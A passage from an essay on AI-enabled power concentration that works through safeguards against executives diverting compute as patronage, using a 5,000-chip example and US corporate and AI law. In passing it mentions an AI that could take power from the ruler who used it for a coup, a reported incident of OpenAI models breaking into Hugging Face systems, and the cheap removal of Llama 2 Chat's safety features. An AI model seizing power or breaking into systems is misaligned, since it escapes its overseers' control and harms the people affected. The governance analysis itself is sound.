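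AI could eventually remove this cost if it were highly capable and completely loyal. However, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because rulers will be unable to predict or control autonomous AI systems and because many citizens will lose their jobs and turn against the regime.

Unreliable AI would be dangerous for a ruler but would not necessarily return power to the public. Davidson told AXRP that a president who wrongly believed his AI was loyal could still use it to carry out a coup. The AI might then take power from him.

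### Could a secure ruler govern well?

Some people who write about AI risk accept that one person or a small group might gain almost total control, but think the result could be good. They argue that many rulers have been cruel because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or were misinformed. A ruler with loyal and extremely capable AI would have no serious rivals, could make everyone rich while giving up little herself, and could get honest advice whenever she asked.

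They also worry about the alternative, in which many people have AI that can design new weapons. One of them might use it to cause a catastrophe, and preventing that could require surveillance so extensive that it would itself concentrate power.

History gives little support to the hope that rulers improve once they are secure. Egorov and Sonin point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had exceptional power over their countries and led them into humanitarian disasters. They also cite evidence that economic and social benefits tend to fall the longer a dictator stays in office. Optimists can reply that these men still feared rivals and relied on frightened officials for information, so they were never as secure as a ruler with loyal AI might be.

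Even if that is right, a leader who reached absolute power through patronage would not be a typical person. She would have spent years rewarding loyalty and removing people who could stop her, and she might still value obedience after she no longer needed it. The optimistic view rests on a prediction about how someone would behave in a position that nobody has held. If the prediction were wrong, nobody else could remove her.

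## Rules, records and divided authority as safeguards

A ruler with loyal AI could ignore any rule, so safeguards against patronage have to work earlier, while others can still notice and reverse an improper allocation. Davidson and colleagues recommend openness about who uses AI, for what and with how much compute. They also want several people and organisations to share control of AI development, and more than one group to have access to the strongest capabilities. They designed these measures to prevent coups, so the measures need some adapting for everyday chip quotas.

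### An executive moves 5% of a cluster

Suppose a publicly traded AI company has a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Its products use 60,000 of them and its research teams share the other 40,000. The chief executive expects a close board vote on her future. A division head who sits on the board promises to support her, and in return she tells the engineers who run the cluster to give his research project 5,000 chips for 90 days, which it would not have won on merit. Those chips are 5% of the cluster, and using them for 90 days amounts to 10.8 million chip hours, worth about $29 million at October 2026 rental prices.

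Without safeguards, few people would see the transfer, because the company's spending and the split between products and research would stay the same. The other research teams would notice that their jobs were waiting longer, but they would not know why. They would now have only 35,000 chips to share. If their jobs had been keeping 34,000 chips busy, their average wait would become about seven times as long in the simplest mathematical model of a queue, which treats the whole pool as one machine.

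### Controls before the chips move

Published criteria would force the chief executive to give a reason that others could check. The company could tell its staff how it ranks projects, for instance by expected revenue, scientific value and readiness to use the chips, and show each project's score beside its quota. Staff could then spot a large quota for a project with a low score. But scores are unreliable for research whose value nobody can predict, and an executive can rewrite the criteria to suit a project she has already chosen. Delaying any change until the next quarter would make such rewriting harder.

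The people who set quotas should not benefit from them. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar separation of duties in building AI models, so that no single team controls every stage and can secretly make a model loyal to someone. In the example, an allocation committee would set the quota, and the division head would have no part in the decision. A rule that excluded only people who receive chips would not cover the chief executive, because she benefits by getting a director's vote. The company would also have to bar her from allocating compute to directors who are about to vote on her position.

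For urgent cases, the company could let her override the committee if two of three designated people approve, including at least one she cannot dismiss. The cluster's software could require their digital signatures before changing the quota. Sastry and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, in which the chips themselves would start a large job only after several parties had signed it. They compare it to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open, and call the idea speculative. Approval software in a single data centre is far simpler, but it protects the pool only if no executive can order an administrator to bypass it.

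She might also try to stay below the limit. If the rule covered transfers of more than 1% of the cluster, she could give the division head 500 chips ten times. The limit should therefore apply to the total each recipient gains over, say, three months.

### Records and the people who read them

The cluster's software already records how much compute each project uses. To expose a favour, the company would also need to record who ordered each change, who approved it and what reason they gave. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to share information about compute use with many of their own employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts. Where secrecy is necessary, the public would get a redacted version.

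*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how much of the compute they use to run models internally goes to models that do sensitive work, such as AI research, averaged over the previous month. This figure could help outsiders judge how quickly a company is automating its research, but it might not change in the example, because the chips only move from some research teams to another. Outsiders would need to see changes for each project to detect that shift.

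Such records are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an overall figure could reveal a company's research strategy, or push competitors to speed up if it showed a large shift towards internal use. They suggest publishing broad summaries and giving the details to regulators, or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements. Project-level records would need at least that much protection.

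An independent auditor could compare the usage records with the approvals and find any unauthorised transfers. Outsiders with good access can find problems that companies miss. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But that was a security test, and nobody is known to have audited an AI company's chip allocations for favouritism.

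An auditor who checked one override in ten would probably miss a single favour. If the chief executive granted one every quarter for two years, the auditor would have about a 57% chance of catching at least one. Checking every large override would be better and should not take long, since there would be few. But an annual audit would usually come after the board had voted and the project had used its chips. The company could give the other teams extra hours later, but it could not recover the time they had lost.

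None of these records would include the promised vote, so evidence of the exchange would probably have to come from a person, such as an assistant who heard the conversation. Whistleblower protection is therefore more important here than its usual last place among safeguards suggests. Davidson and colleagues call it a failsafe and recommend secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. They also suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A simpler version would be software that notifies the board's audit committee of every large override, so that engineers don't have to risk their careers to report one.

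### Other suppliers and wider access

Having several suppliers would reduce the harm done by the favour, though it would not expose it. The teams that lost chips could rent replacements if they had their own budgets, although in a shortage they might struggle to find 5,000 chips for only 90 days. Davidson and colleagues would go further and encourage different companies to design chips, train models and sell access to them, so that fewer executives control every stage.

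They recommend sharing AI capabilities according to how dangerous each one is. Most people should have access to AI that is good at planning and strategy. AI that can find software flaws should go first to people who protect critical systems, and AI that can do AI research should be available to a developer's employees and auditors. Only a few people should have access to military capabilities, and several government bodies should oversee them.

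Access to a model helps much less without the compute to use it well, so a sharing rule should also guarantee auditors and other important users a minimum amount of compute.

The table applies each safeguard to the 5,000 chips.

| Safeguard | What it would record | Who would see it | Who could reverse the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A low score beside a large quota | The company's staff | The allocation committee |
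| Separation of duties | A request to the committee, and who withdrew from the decision | Committee members | The committee |
| Several approvals | Who signed, who refused and why | The approvers and the cluster's engineers | The approvers, by refusing before the chips move |
| Shared usage records | 5,000 chips moving to a named project | A regulator or outside expert | Nobody directly, but a regulator could question the board |
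| Independent audit | A transfer without valid approval | The board's audit committee | The board |
| Whistleblower protection | The order, and perhaps the promised vote | An internal investigator or a public authority | The board or a court |
| Several suppliers | Chips that the other teams rented elsewhere | Finance staff | Nobody, but the teams could replace some capacity |
| Wider access | Who can use which models, and how much | Staff and auditors | Nobody |

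Suppose the company has all these safeguards and lets the chief executive make an emergency transfer that expires after 72 hours unless two approvers sign it. She claims an emergency and transfers chips to a division head. The software notifies the approvers and the audit committee, who see that he is a director with a low-scoring project. The approvers refuse to sign, and the chips go back on the fourth day. By then he has received 360,000 chip hours, worth about $1 million, which is one-thirtieth of what she promised him.

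If the approvers are her friends and sign anyway, he gets all 90 days. The outside expert might see the transfer at the end of the quarter, and the auditor might see it later. By then she may have won the vote, and the audit report would go to the board that kept her in office.

### What company law and rules for officials cover

Company law already prohibits the bargain in the example. Directors and senior executives owe their company a duty of loyalty, and a chief executive who spends $29 million of its compute to keep her job breaches it. The breach would be hard to prove. Courts usually defer to business decisions unless the person who made them had a conflict of interest, and she would say that she believed in the project. Shareholders would also have trouble getting evidence. Since 2025, Delaware law has largely limited the records they can demand to formal documents such as board minutes,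 which would not normally include a cluster's usage logs. Tesla's investors learned about its diverted chips only from leaked emails.

American securities rules require publicly traded companies to disclose most transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or one of their close relatives has a material interest. The rules would probably cover an allocation of 5,000 chips to a start-up that the division head owned. They would probably not cover an allocation to a project inside the company, and they do not apply to privately held AI companies.

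Federal conflict-of-interest law limits which officials can take part in allocating public compute or approving chip sales. It bars most executive branch employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of their spouse or minor children. The law exempts the president and does not stop an official from favouring a political ally when no money is involved.

Another federal law addresses patronage much more directly. Under it, promising someone a benefit that an Act of Congress makes possible, such as a job or contract, is a crime if the benefit is a reward for political activity or for supporting a candidate or party. Computing time on a federally funded cluster would probably count as such a benefit. But prosecutors would have to prove the exchange, and they work for the same government as the official who made the promise.

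Procurement law gives competitors a reason to look for favouritism. Federal agencies usually have to hold an open competition when they buy computing services, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A protest normally pauses the contract, and the office rules within 100 days. But agencies can skip the competition in urgent cases or for national security. The rules also cover only what the government buys, so they do not apply when a committee gives a favoured researcher time on machines the government already has.

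Congress can oversee export licences, but it does so mostly in private. The relevant committees can ask the Commerce Department for licence files, which they must normally keep confidential. A 2025 law also requires an annual report, but it covers only applications to sell to blacklisted companies in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Congress would have learned little from either source about G42's purchases after July 2026, because the government had exempted the company from needing a licence. Congress can vote to overturn such an exemption, but the president can veto the resolution.

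*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent AI oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence. Such a body could investigate a diversion of computing power without waiting for shareholders to discover it or for the majority party to agree to investigate its own president. It would help only if the government could not easily dismiss its members.

### New laws on advanced AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI since September 2025, but none appears to require companies to disclose how they divide compute between projects. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, and companies have to disclose little about internal use.

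California's law, SB 53, goes somewhat further. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must send the state's emergency office a summary of these assessments, normally every three months, but the public cannot see the summaries.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, certain crimes by unsupervised AI, or AI that escapes control. Giving a director chips in exchange for a vote does not fit this definition. The law's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, so the engineer who moved the 5,000 chips would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which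 protects employees who report illegal conduct.

SB 53 could still help indirectly, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework required several people to approve large compute transfers, a chief executive who ignored the rule would expose the company to a fine. The company must also publish any important change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so she could not quietly delete the rule. But companies decide whether to include such a rule, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with a $29 million favour.

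An Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 adds a way to check whether large developers follow their frameworks. It requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that two state authorities will get the full audit reports and the public will get redacted summaries. An auditor would have to look for the 5,000-chip transfer only if the company's framework prohibited it.

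California's whistleblower rules already require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates for the person who reported, and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois rules as stronger because they include these three requirements. California also withholds a summary from any executive or director whom the report accuses, so the chief executive in the example would not automatically learn of a complaint against her.

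New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frameworks to cover internal governance and risks from internal use, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law has no whistleblower provisions. A European code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model internally, including to develop other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify which details to give.

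The Frontier Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Congress had not passed any of the proposed federal requirements by November (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks their claims. This is reasonable for safety testing, where companies have to make claims, but it does little about allocation, because the government has nothing to check if a company doesn't say who gets its chips.

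California has a better opportunity with CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 proposes. If the state funds the work, a group of 14 people will recommend how to choose the cluster's users, and they could propose rules against favouritism before there are any chips to allocate. One state official appoints eight of the 14, so authority over the recommendations is poorly divided. But the group would dissolve after making them, so its members would not allocate the chips themselves.

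### Costs and ways around the safeguards

Monitoring compute can itself concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that a central store of information about compute would attract spies and criminals, and that leaks could reveal trade secrets or intensify competition between developers. An agency with project-level records from every leading company would know all their research priorities. A corrupt official could pass this information to a favoured competitor as a new way to reward a supporter.

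Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting only necessary information, leaving small users alone and reviewing the rules at least once a year. They also recommend internal inspectors, public reports and the right to challenge a regulator in court. Future hardware might be able to show a regulator whether a computation complied with the rules without revealing anything else. Each company could keep its own allocation records and show an auditor only the large overrides, which would avoid a central store. But an auditor paid by the company may not want to upset its chief executive.

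Companies may also resist keeping detailed records because a court could later use them as evidence. That worry is understandable, but the same risk is why the records would deter favouritism. A law requiring every large developer to keep them would at least prevent careful companies from being at a disadvantage.

Approval rules can slow urgent work. If Sergey Brin was right that Google's Gemini model needed more chips quickly, a long committee process could have harmed the company more than any favouritism would. Temporary overrides solve much of this problem if the company limits how often an executive can renew them.

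Another problem with giving several people a veto is that each gains considerable power and can block useful projects, as Sastry and colleagues point out. An approver might even demand chips for a favourite project in return for a signature. If a decision needs two approvals out of three, rather than all three, no single person can hold it up.

Committees can also lose their independence, especially if the chief executive chooses their members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's structure, alleges warning signs of weak oversight by the nonprofit meant to supervise the company. One of its examples is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident did not concern compute allocation, and a security failure can happen even under a diligent board. Fixed terms and members appointed by different bodies would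 make a committee harder to control, but neither would help much against a founder who controls most of the shareholders' votes.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader may abolish the safeguards, but give several reasons to adopt them anyway. A leader cannot unilaterally change a contract with another organisation, and other powerful people may defend rules that protect them. It is also harder to find an excuse to remove rules that impose little burden. Some leaders might abuse their power only if it were easy, so even an obstacle they could remove might stop them. This last argument is particularly convincing for compute, because a favour may take one phone call and feel like an ordinary management decision.

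Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders will support safeguards because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This reason is less persuasive to someone who already controls a large pool of chips and has a good idea who would benefit. It is more persuasive before one company or government has a large lead, which is a reason to adopt the rules early.

Wider access can also give more people dangerous capabilities. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but it has to decide whom to trust. A place on the list of trusted users could become a reward for support, so the developer would need published criteria and outside approval for that list as well.
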